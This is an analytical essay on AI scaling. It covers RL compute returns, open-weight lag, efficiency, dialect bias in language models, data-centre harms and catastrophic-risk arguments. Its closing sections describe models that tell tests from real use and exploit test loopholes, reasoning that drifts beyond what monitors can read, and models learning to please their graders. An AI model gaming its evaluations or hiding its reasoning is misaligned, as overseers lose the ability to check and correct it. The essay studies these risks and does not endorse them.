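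Developers could nevertheless scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute at first, because they had used so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total compute for training by only 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that level by July 2025. Ord estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, compared with a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. He concludes that the main way left to improve models with more compute is to let them reason for longer, which a company has to pay for every time a model answers a question.

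That conclusion depends on his claim that pretraining had stalled. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, also by Ord, contrasts the millionfold growth in pretraining from GPT-1 to GPT-4 with the tenfold growth that followed. Epoch AI agreed with him about the cost of reinforcement learning. It cited an estimate that developers could scale this training tenfold every four months, but thought the growth could not last much more than a year. Unlike Ord, it expected developers to return to larger pretraining runs once reinforcement learning was no longer cheap, and it predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, had made a similar argument, which Transformer quoted, that developers would return to pretraining once the returns from reasoning fell to the same level.

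Ord's charts are also weak evidence for a general law. They all come from OpenAI, which removed the numbers from o1's compute axes, and they mostly concern one kind of mathematics problem. Better training methods could get more from each FLOP than OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025.

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot started from the same base as Kimi K3 and gave it substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the new model a score that would shrink the gap between the best closed model and the best model with downloadable parameters from 12 points to 3, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. So reinforcement learning was still producing large gains a year after Ord wrote. But his argument was about how much compute such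 gains require, and the result can't test that without a figure for the additional compute.

He was right that inference compute matters a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives OpenAI's model a score of 43 on the firm's index at the lowest effort setting and 57 at the highest. The two settings use the same parameters and training and differ only in the amount of reasoning. Anyone who compares two models at different settings may therefore mistake extra inference for better training.

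The cost of inference also falls over time, which makes Ord's conclusion less discouraging than it sounds. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year. At that rate, an ability that was initially 30 times too expensive for ordinary use would become affordable in about 16 months. But another Epoch AI summary gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

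### Where things stood at the end of 2026

Epoch's prediction about GPT-6 is hard to check because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses that the biggest pretraining runs of 2026 reached about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If so, developers resumed large pretraining runs slightly earlier than You expected in 2025, when he did not foresee a 10^27 FLOP run before 2027.

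The same essay predicts that a frontier model in 2028 will have about 24 times as many parameters and use 15 times the compute, but with too little data to make full use of them. Hooker predicts less than fourfold growth under the current architecture, so one of the two forecasts should prove clearly wrong.

It is now hard to argue that progress has stopped. When Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised set. Between the two scores, Epoch audited the problems and corrected many of them, as *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* announces. But even if the faulty problems were impossible to solve, a 2025 model could still have scored well over 50%, so the corrections cannot account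 for most of the rise.

The FrontierMath result also shows the risk of predicting a limit from a single test. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fitted an S-shaped curve to models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. The curve levels off near 95%, and Shukla concluded that each further tenfold increase in compute would add only one or two percentage points. But a percentage score cannot exceed 100, so it must level off even if models keep improving. MMLU-Pro was running out of questions that could distinguish between models, while FrontierMath still had plenty. FrontierMath Tier 4 has now run out too, so a plateau in its scores would be equally weak evidence of a limit.

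The jump on FrontierMath does not isolate the effect of scale. Between July 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI changed its pretraining, its reinforcement learning and how much its models reason, and it has not published a comparison that varies these one at a time.

#### How closely smaller developers follow

If scale were decisive, companies with much less compute should fall steadily further behind. The best test is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long they took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

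Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier comparison over 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may therefore be tuning open models to well-known tests. Even a short delay can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) notes that in early December, after newer closed models had come out, Kimi was about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index.

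Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter Interconnects (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*) that he is still surprised that the closed labs' advantage in compute has not given them a growing lead. He considers closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. Even so, a lead of a few months is small given how much more compute the closed labs have, which supports Hooker's view that scale alone is a poor guide to performance.

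Kimi K3 does not support the view that small models are enough. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times GPT-3's. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter version. K3 is still enormous, but it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less compute per token than its size suggests. Earlier open-weight models also grew to catch up. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, they closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, with a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama.

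The gap also does not show how the followers caught up. American security agencies and AI companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. If distillation explains most of their success, they depend on American training runs and could not have advanced so quickly alone. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own architecture. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. That is reasonable evidence against total reliance, but it does not settle how much distillation contributed, since the defences may not stop all distillation and a developer can keep using outputs it collected earlier.

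#### Compute and efficiency together

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, because the runs with the most compute did not necessarily produce the best models.

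Progress nevertheless sped up. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. This favours Hooker's emphasis on methods. According to another study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, on at least some benchmarks. But reasoning training also made additional compute useful at two more stages, so it is hard to count it purely as a substitute for scale.

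Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less training compute a given level of performance requires each year. Epoch estimates that the requirement halves about every eight months, which makes training 2.8 times as efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with a guess of about four times by Dario Amodei and an estimate of about three times by Gundlach and colleagues. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60 times, by tracking the least compute any model had yet used to reach each level. A reader of that essay replied that the high figure depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. The high estimate may therefore fairly describe how fast followers can catch up with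 an inefficient leader, but the estimates near three are more useful for judging progress at the frontier.

If Epoch's two figures are right, multiplying them gives about a 14-fold increase in "effective" training compute a year, slightly more than the twelvefold gain Ord derived from earlier estimates. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of that increase comes from additional compute and 40% from greater efficiency. If training compute stopped growing, progress would therefore slow considerably but continue.

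Efficiency and scale are harder to separate than the arithmetic implies. Measured efficiency includes gains from better data and from distillation, both of which may rely on large models. Researchers also discover better methods by running experiments, which use compute not counted in the final training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. That spending covered both research and serving customers. If companies had to cut research compute, efficiency might also improve more slowly, but nobody has measured by how much.

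### Is more ability worth its price?

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2026) accepts that larger models will be better but argues that they are still a waste of money. He compares language models with airliners, which people in the 1960s expected to keep getting faster. Boeing was then putting most of its effort into a supersonic aircraft and treated the 747 as a secondary project. Sixty years later, airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the flight time across the Atlantic was not worth the expense and the noise.

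Raffel says training costs are growing about fivefold a year and cites leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training. Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year but its cost only 3.5-fold, because chips provide more compute per dollar each year. Even at the lower rate, a $10 billion bill would exceed $120 billion after two years. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) had already warned that models' needs were growing faster than the available compute.

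Raffel weighs these costs against the small benefit of extra ability for ordinary tasks. He retells a story about a programmer who asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a minor display bug. The model built its own system for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better. He also asks whether a model that gives people taco recipes needs to solve open problems in mathematics. People can already run useful coding models on home computers, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, so he suggests that researchers should concentrate on shrinking models that are good enough.

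The best reply is that people keep finding new things to use better models for. Lambert writes in Interconnects that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and that he and many others still pay for them even though open models have improved. A better model may do work that the previous one could not do at all, whereas a faster aircraft makes the same journey in less time. Plenty of such work also remains. *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

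Raffel is probably right about a growing share of everyday uses, and Lambert about the most demanding ones. But the frontier companies have to fund their next training runs from what customers spend, or from what investors expect customers to spend. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Kimi scored 55 to Claude Opus 5.5's 58 at half the price. If most customers decide that three points are not worth double the price, the remaining demand will have to support training costs that more than triple each year. Customers' choices also don't account for burdens on other people, such as the energy use that Raffel mentions, so a larger model could be profitable and still not be worth building.

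## What does scale do to groups that AI already serves badly?

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published less than a year after GPT-3, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that ever larger language models would harm marginalised groups while doing little for them. Their claim that language models do not understand anything has become better known than this argument. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument by comparing models of different sizes. The clearest experiments concern prejudice against speakers of African American English.

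### From bigger models to harm

Bender and colleagues begin by citing an estimate that developing one translation model, including an automated search for a good design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. The estimate was far too high. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google, where the search took place, put its real emissions at about 3 tonnes. But the objection is mainly that the harms and benefits of large models fall on different people. Emissions from English models contribute to the rising seas that will probably cover the Maldives by 2100, yet nobody was building anything comparable in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. High financial costs also limit who can do research, and therefore which languages get good models.

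The next part of the argument is that even when a developer collects much of the web as training text, each stage of collection favours people who already dominate online. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links that Reddit users had posted. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to keep web pages that resembled the GPT-2 training text. The developers of another widely used dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex, and so lost pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Harassment also drives some groups off popular sites. The text ages too, so a model keeps repeating older attitudes until somebody can afford to retrain it.

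Larger datasets are also harder to inspect. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for when nobody documents a dataset while collecting it and it becomes too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, people harmed by the model cannot trace the cause. Bender and colleagues recommend collecting only as much text as developers have the budget to document.

Finally, fluent machine-generated text misleads readers, who automatically look for a speaker's intention behind a well-formed sentence and find one even if no speaker exists. They may trust false statements or absorb stereotypes, and extremists can, with little effort, fill a recruitment forum with posts that seem to come from fellow believers. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". A less fluent translation might have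 made the police suspicious of the software.

Only some of these steps depend on size.

| Step | What grows with size | What depends on how developers build and use models |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental and financial cost | Compute for training and for each answer | Efficiency, source of electricity, number of users |
| Unrepresentative text | Little, if the extra text comes from the same sources | Choice of sources and filters, frequency of retraining |
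| Undocumented data | Amount of text to inspect | Budget for inspecting and describing it |
| Misleading fluency | Fluency, and the personal details that a model memorises | Labels on machine-written text, and who answers for errors |

How hard training data is to document depends on the size of the dataset rather than the size of the model. Meta trained the small Llama 3 8B on about fifty times as many tokens as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Switching to small models like this would make each answer cheaper but leave the documentation problem as bad as before. Today's small models also write at least as fluently as GPT-3 did, so fluency no longer requires a large model. The complaint that training text is unrepresentative would apply to a model of any size trained on the same pages.

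### Does a language model understand anything?

The paper's title comes from a separate claim by Bender and colleagues, that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that joins pieces of language according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. They argue that a language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings, but training text contains only the forms, so a model that does well on a test of understanding must be exploiting patterns in the wording. They cite experiments in which researchers removed such patterns from the tests, and they worry that work on ever larger models leads the field away from real understanding.

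This has proved a poor guide to what models would be able to do. GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all of FrontierMath's research-level problems, whose wording does not give away the answers. One premise also no longer holds. The training signal now includes more than the forms found in text, because developers train models partly on whether a program ran correctly or an answer was right.

The claim can still be true by definition. If meaning requires an intention to communicate with somebody, a model may lack it however much mathematics it can do. A defender might add that mathematics consists of manipulating forms, which such a parrot should do well. But then the claim no longer rules out any particular task, and it gives no reason to expect progress to stop. The paper's warnings about harm do not depend on the claim, because a model that solves research-level problems can still rate a job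 applicant lower for writing in a dialect.

### Prejudice against a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method in which linguists play volunteers recordings in two dialects and ask them to judge the speakers' characters. Hofmann's team gave language models 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar, and the same tweets rewritten in standard American English. One tweet contains "they be feelin too real", and its counterpart has "they feel too real". The team put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave each of 37 adjectives as the next word. They repeated the test with 2,000 tweets from each dialect, this time not matched in meaning, and got similar results.

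None of these prompts mentions race, so the team calls any prejudice they reveal covert. A second set names the person's race to test for overt prejudice. In the overt test, GPT-4's top five adjectives for Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". In the covert test, its top five for speakers of the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". On average, the adjectives that the models linked most strongly to the dialect were more negative than any set that researchers had recorded from Americans since such studies began in 1933. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that the models were not simply marking down all non-standard writing.

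The team then asked the models for decisions, and the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), reports the results. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of the tweets in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. GPT-4 chose death less often than most of the others, but its relative gap was larger, at 10.5% for African American English and 6.2% for standard English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. These figures show that dialect alone can change a model's output, but they cannot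 predict how often it would change a real verdict, because no court decides cases on the basis of a tweet.

#### What changed with size

To compare models of different sizes, the team measured how strongly each one linked the dialect, or the word "Black", to the stereotypes recorded in 1933. A score of zero means no link, and a negative score means the model favoured the other adjectives. The scores are logarithmic, so 0.113 means the dialect made stereotypical adjectives about 12% more likely relative to the others.

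| Model | Parameters | Covert score | Overt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, smallest version | 60 million | 0.005 | 0.088 |
| T5, largest version tested | 2.8 billion | 0.113 | −0.091 |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 130 million | 0.118 | −0.058 |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 360 million | 0.166 | −0.090 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 120 million | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 1.6 billion | 0.089 | 0.041 |
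| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.153 | 0.135 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 0.187 | −0.119 |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that larger models have more covert and less overt prejudice. T5 and RoBERTa fit this pattern, but GPT-2's scores hardly differ between its smallest and largest versions. GPT-3 fits only the covert half of the pattern, because it is far larger than the models above it in the table but has the highest overt score of all.

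GPT-3.5 is about the same size as GPT-3, but OpenAI also trained it on people's ratings of its answers. It scores much lower than GPT-3 on overt prejudice and slightly higher on covert prejudice, though the covert difference could be chance. In the largest models tested, human feedback, not size, reduced overt prejudice. The scores also vary considerably with the wording of the prompt. The study is strong evidence that neither size nor human feedback removes dialect prejudice, and weaker evidence that size makes it worse.

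A larger model might be more prejudiced because it fits its training text more closely, including what people on the web write about the dialect or to mock it. The smallest T5 predicted text in the dialect so badly that it may have had little prejudice to reveal. Genuine examples of the dialect are also scarce. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier findings that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning, often prefer standard English. If so, training after pretraining could reinforce the prejudice.

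### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Recent models show bias against dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to label short texts written in both African American English and standard English. On average, the models called the author hireable 30 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English, and called the tone professional 77 points less often. All 19 models leaned the same way on both questions. The hiring result is more troubling, because some people would say that "professional" ordinarily just means standard English. However, every model labelled the same 15 pairs of self-introductions for these two questions, and Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so any oddity in those pairs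 would affect all 19 results.

Names had the opposite effect on hireability ratings. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names slightly higher than people with White names, by 3 points on average, and the advantage for Arab names was nearly 8 points. The same models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined and more aggressive. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that auditors look for. Anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" on a CV and compare the scores, but fewer people think of rewriting the cover letter in another dialect.

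Other hiring studies also find that bias has changed direction without disappearing. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. The oldest, GPT-3.5, favoured White applicants by 2.1 percentage points, while some newer models favoured Black applicants. The direction varied with the model's age, developer and size. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in job adverts led some models to favour non-White candidates, whereas phrases about "cultural fit" led some to penalise them.

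The claim that overt prejudice has faded is less secure. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used Hofmann's method on other models and found that all of them were negative about African Americans even when the prompt named the group. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models on seven dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic. All ten linked dialect speakers with negative traits such as being uneducated, and describing someone as a dialect writer increased the bias more than showing the model a sample of the dialect. Hofmann's overt test named a race and Bui's named a dialect, which may be why the results seem to contradict each other. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, likewise found that naming African American English made the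 bias worse. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race without giving dialects the same attention.

#### Does size matter in the newer studies?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, reported the strongest effect of model size. They tested eight Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, for stereotypes about race, gender, age and disability. In the explicit test, they asked each model whether it agreed with a stereotype. In the implicit test, they had it fill two blanks from a shuffled list, for instance by pairing one name with "good" and another with "bad". In the largest model, explicit bias had fallen to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but implicit bias had risen to about 0.72. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) describes a similar split between GPT-3 and GPT-4o.

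A model choosing at random can still score well above zero on the implicit measure. If the list contains five names from each group, a model that picks any two at random will match the stereotype 28% of the time, and one that picks a random name from each group will match it half the time. Six leading models scored between 27% and 46% on race, which is hard to tell from random choice. Their scores for gender and occupation, from 73% to 100%, are much stronger evidence of stereotyping. Some of the rise with size may come from larger models making consistent choices where small ones pick almost at random. The eight Llama models also differ in more than size, since they span several generations and Meta trained the newer ones on far more text.

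Other comparisons find a weaker link with size or none. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) correlated models' parameter counts with their racial bias on five tests. Larger models were significantly more biased on three of the five when the prompt put two groups side by side, but the correlation was not significant on any test when the prompt presented one group at a time. The side-by-side result matters because employers usually compare applicants. Kondapally and colleagues found that extra training could reduce some dialect bias when a model read one tweet at a time, but that the improvement often did not carry over to direct comparisons.

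*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when a person's group is only hinted at. Among open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, it found no clear benefit from size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest bias score, 0.39, compared with 0.23 for a Mistral model a tenth as large. But three closed models had almost no bias on the same questions. Their developers don't disclose their sizes, so we can't tell whether scale or training explains the result. It does show that a capable model can avoid this kind of stereotyping, at least on this kind of test.

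### Languages with little text

Bender and colleagues pointed out that more than 90% of the world's languages, with over a billion speakers between them, had little or no support from language technology. Many are "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text however many people speak them. Under the Chinchilla formula, a larger model cannot make up for that shortage by itself, because adding parameters does not reduce the error from limited data. With the published constants, that error is about 1.12 for a model trained on 1 billion tokens and 0.14 for one trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion.

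However, the formula describes a single body of mostly English text, and a multilingual model can apply some of what it learns in one language to another. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) suggests that classical scaling laws may not carry over directly to low-resource languages. It also cites evidence that training on many languages together helps those with the least text.

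Whether scale has narrowed the gap with English depends on how one measures it. Suppose a larger model raises its score from 40% to 70% in Hausa and from 70% to 90% in English. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, but Hausa speakers go from getting twice as many wrong answers as English speakers to getting three times as many. Either way, Hausa speakers get more right answers than they did before.

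Real models have improved in absolute terms. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model scored 78.5% on a general-knowledge exam translated into Swahili, higher than GPT-3.5's 70.1% in English. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English. OpenAI had changed much more than size between the two models, though, so the gain is not due to scale alone.

Hofmann's preprint offers a cleaner comparison, between models that share an architecture and training text but differ in size. However, it concerns a dialect, and the models are old. From the smallest T5 to the largest tested, perplexity fell from 89 to 21 on African American English and from 32 to 10 on standard English. The absolute gap shrank by about 81%, but the ratio fell only from 2.8 to 2.1. For GPT-2, the ratio fell only from 3.3 to 3.1. Larger models were much better at predicting text in the dialect, but they improved almost as much, in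 proportion, on standard English.

As of October 2026, every model evaluated in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) still did better in English than on average in African languages. Translation into those languages was especially difficult. Performance was broadly better in languages with more text on the web, with Zulu and Hausa in the middle and Wolof near the bottom. This pattern supports the explanation that scarce data causes the gap, but the report covered few languages and evaluated all the models at one time, so it doesn't measure what increasing model size would achieve.

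#### What a small, dedicated model can do

*The African Languages Lab* (2025) took a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters and trained it further on African languages. Before this training, its translations were close to useless. Afterwards, it could be compared with Google Translate in 22 languages, on a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Language | Dedicated 1-billion-parameter model | Google Translate |
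|---|---|---|
| Twi | 46.8 | 31.5 |
| Yoruba | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| Swahili | 72.3 | 75.8 |
| Kinyarwanda | 24.7 | 70.3 |

So a tiny model can beat a large company's product in a language the company has neglected, but can lose badly where the company has plenty of data. A higher score can still mean a poor translation, as it does for the 30.9 in Yoruba. The project could not evaluate nine further languages because they had too little training text or no standard test.

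These results support Hooker's view that methods and data can substitute for size. They don't show that communities could do without large models, because Meta had partly distilled this Llama model from larger ones. Text in the right language was scarce, and somebody had to find or write it. That work costs much less than a frontier training run, but frontier developers have little commercial reason to pay for it when a language's speakers are few or poor.

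### Data work, electricity, water and air

Building a model can also harm people who may never use it. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had read and labelled descriptions of murder and child sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text. They took home less than $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Model size does not determine these wages. The amount of such work depends more on how developers filter text and score outputs than on model size, and programs now do some of the scoring that people used to do. But a developer who gathers text indiscriminately will need somebody to look at the worst of it. Bender and colleagues' advice to select text carefully from the start could therefore protect workers as well as users.

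Electricity use is easier to connect to scale. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, as Enlit World reported. In November 2026 it projected about 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for roughly three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable. That share would be nearly 390 terawatt-hours. Much of it will come from answering users' questions rather than from training. Bender and colleagues noted in 2021 that the cost of using a model could greatly exceed the cost of training it. A smaller model uses less electricity per answer, but total consumption can still rise if low prices attract enough new users.

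Data centres also use water, to cool their chips and at the power stations that supply them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed around 800 billion. National totals are a poor measure of the harm, because a litre matters more in a desert than beside a large river. A cooling system that saves water may also use more electricity, which shifts the burden to people near a power station.

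MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality*, published in November 2026, describes research which found that pollution from generating data centres' electricity can affect communities far away, with some of the highest impacts in the American Midwest. Conley (2026) reports the scale of the damage in *Data center pollution linked to hundreds of premature deaths per year*. Data centres also store photographs and stream films, so AI is responsible for only a share of these deaths. That share will grow if the IEA's projection is right and the electricity comes from fossil fuels.

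#### Who lives next to a data centre?

In the United States, Black neighbourhoods are about twice as likely as White ones to contain a data centre, according to research reported in November by Mahoney (2026) in *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say*. They are also less likely to get a public hearing before construction begins. *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center* (Gault, 2026) gives the figure as 2.6 times for neighbourhoods with a Hispanic majority and 4.2 times for those with an Asian majority.

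These ratios do not show that companies choose sites because of race. Data centres cluster around cities, fibre-optic cables and industrial land, and so do many minority neighbourhoods. The very high figure for Asian neighbourhoods is probably due partly to places like Silicon Valley, which have long had both data centres and Asian neighbourhoods. The difference in public hearings is harder to explain by geography. If it remains when places with similar zoning rules are compared, some residents had less chance to object to the same kind of building.

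The ratios also measure how close people live to data centres, not how much pollution they are exposed to. Someone beside a data centre that draws its power from a distant coal plant may breathe cleaner air than someone beside the plant. Living nearby matters most when the operator generates electricity on or close to the site. *AI's Data Center Boom Keeps Finding Black Communities* (Blackmore, 2026) describes a community in Georgia fighting a quickly built power plant meant to supply AI data centres. To find out whose health suffers overall, researchers would have to combine the pollution models with data on who lives downwind.

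### What larger models offer the same groups

Bender and colleagues considered the objection that giving up on larger models would deny benefits to the people they wanted to protect. Their example was automatic captioning, which can give deaf and hard-of-hearing people access to films and meetings and had improved partly because of better language models. They replied that the largest models were too slow for live captions and that there might be other ways to improve speech recognition. They suggested that if large models proved essential, developers could keep them for such uses and try to limit the harm from the text they generate, for instance by watermarking it. They also doubted that automatic captions would ever be good enough to replace human ones.

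The objection is stronger now than it was in 2021. The same model that answers in English can answer in Swahili, read a letter aloud or explain a form in plain words, so its developer doesn't have to build a separate product for each group. Even if a small community could build a good translation model, it would struggle to pay for all these functions. Size may also make some kinds of bias easier to correct. Zhao and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Deep Ganguli and others at Anthropic, in which larger models with more human feedback were better at reducing bias in their own answers. An employer could use that ability, but only if somebody thinks to ask for it and the model can detect that kind of bias.

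People already get many of these benefits from existing models, and distillation can pass some of them on to cheaper ones, so the benefits don't require every new model to be larger than the last. The case for a larger model depends on what it would add for these groups. The evidence on languages suggests that more text in Wolof would help Wolof speakers more than another tenfold increase in compute spent mostly on English.

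The gains and losses also reach different people. A student in Nairobi may learn a great deal from a model, while generating the model's electricity may worsen a child's asthma in Ohio. Both may belong to groups that technology companies have neglected, but the student's gain does not compensate the child.

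## Does greater scale bring catastrophic risk closer?

Some people oppose further scaling because they fear a disaster that nobody could undo. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it could affect about a tenth of the world's population but, unlike an existential risk, would leave civilisation able to recover eventually. They link both kinds to scaling, because the scaling that helps models write better code might also make them better at deceiving people or copying themselves to other computers. The argument from scale to catastrophe has four premises:

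1. Scaling gives models more general ability.
2. Their ability grows faster than people's means of checking what aims they will pursue.
3. A very capable model with the wrong aims, or in the wrong hands, could do irreversible damage.
4. Competition leaves developers less time to find and correct mistakes.

If all four are true, further scaling makes a catastrophe more likely unless methods of checking catch up or competition eases. A model's "aims" here are whatever its behaviour consistently works towards, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

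Only the premise that scaling brings general ability is about scale. The evidence for it is good, but better methods also improve ability and could make a model dangerous without more compute. A freeze on compute would therefore probably delay the danger rather than remove it.

The premise about checking is relevant to scale only if making models larger, or training them longer, makes them harder to check. How much damage a model could do depends on its abilities, however it acquired them. Competition depends on how companies and governments behave, though scaling affects it in two ways. The cost of a frontier model limits the number of competitors, but it also pressures each of them to earn the money back quickly.

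### Are more capable models harder to check?

Developers can test how a model behaves, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or examine its internal activity. Testing has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI reports that more capable models appear more aware of their situation, which has already affected tests of whether models behave as their developers intend.

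Reading a model's reasoning may also become harder as developers do more reinforcement learning. Models trained this way sometimes reason in odd or seemingly nonsensical language. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proves that this language can drift without limit when a program checks only whether the final answer is right, but not when a model is trained to imitate examples. In his experiments, the drift appeared when models had to learn kinds of reasoning they could not already produce. He also proves that restricting the drift restricts the reward a model can expect to earn.

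If this holds for frontier models, a company that wants readable reasoning will have to accept somewhat worse performance. But a proof that language can drift without limit doesn't show how far it will drift in practice, or how far it can drift before a person or a monitoring program can no longer follow it. The result concerns reinforcement learning on new kinds of task, so it gives no reason to expect a larger pretraining run to cause the same problem.

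### Do models learn to please their graders?

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to do what they intend. But the model could instead learn to do whatever its grader (the program that scores its outputs) rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

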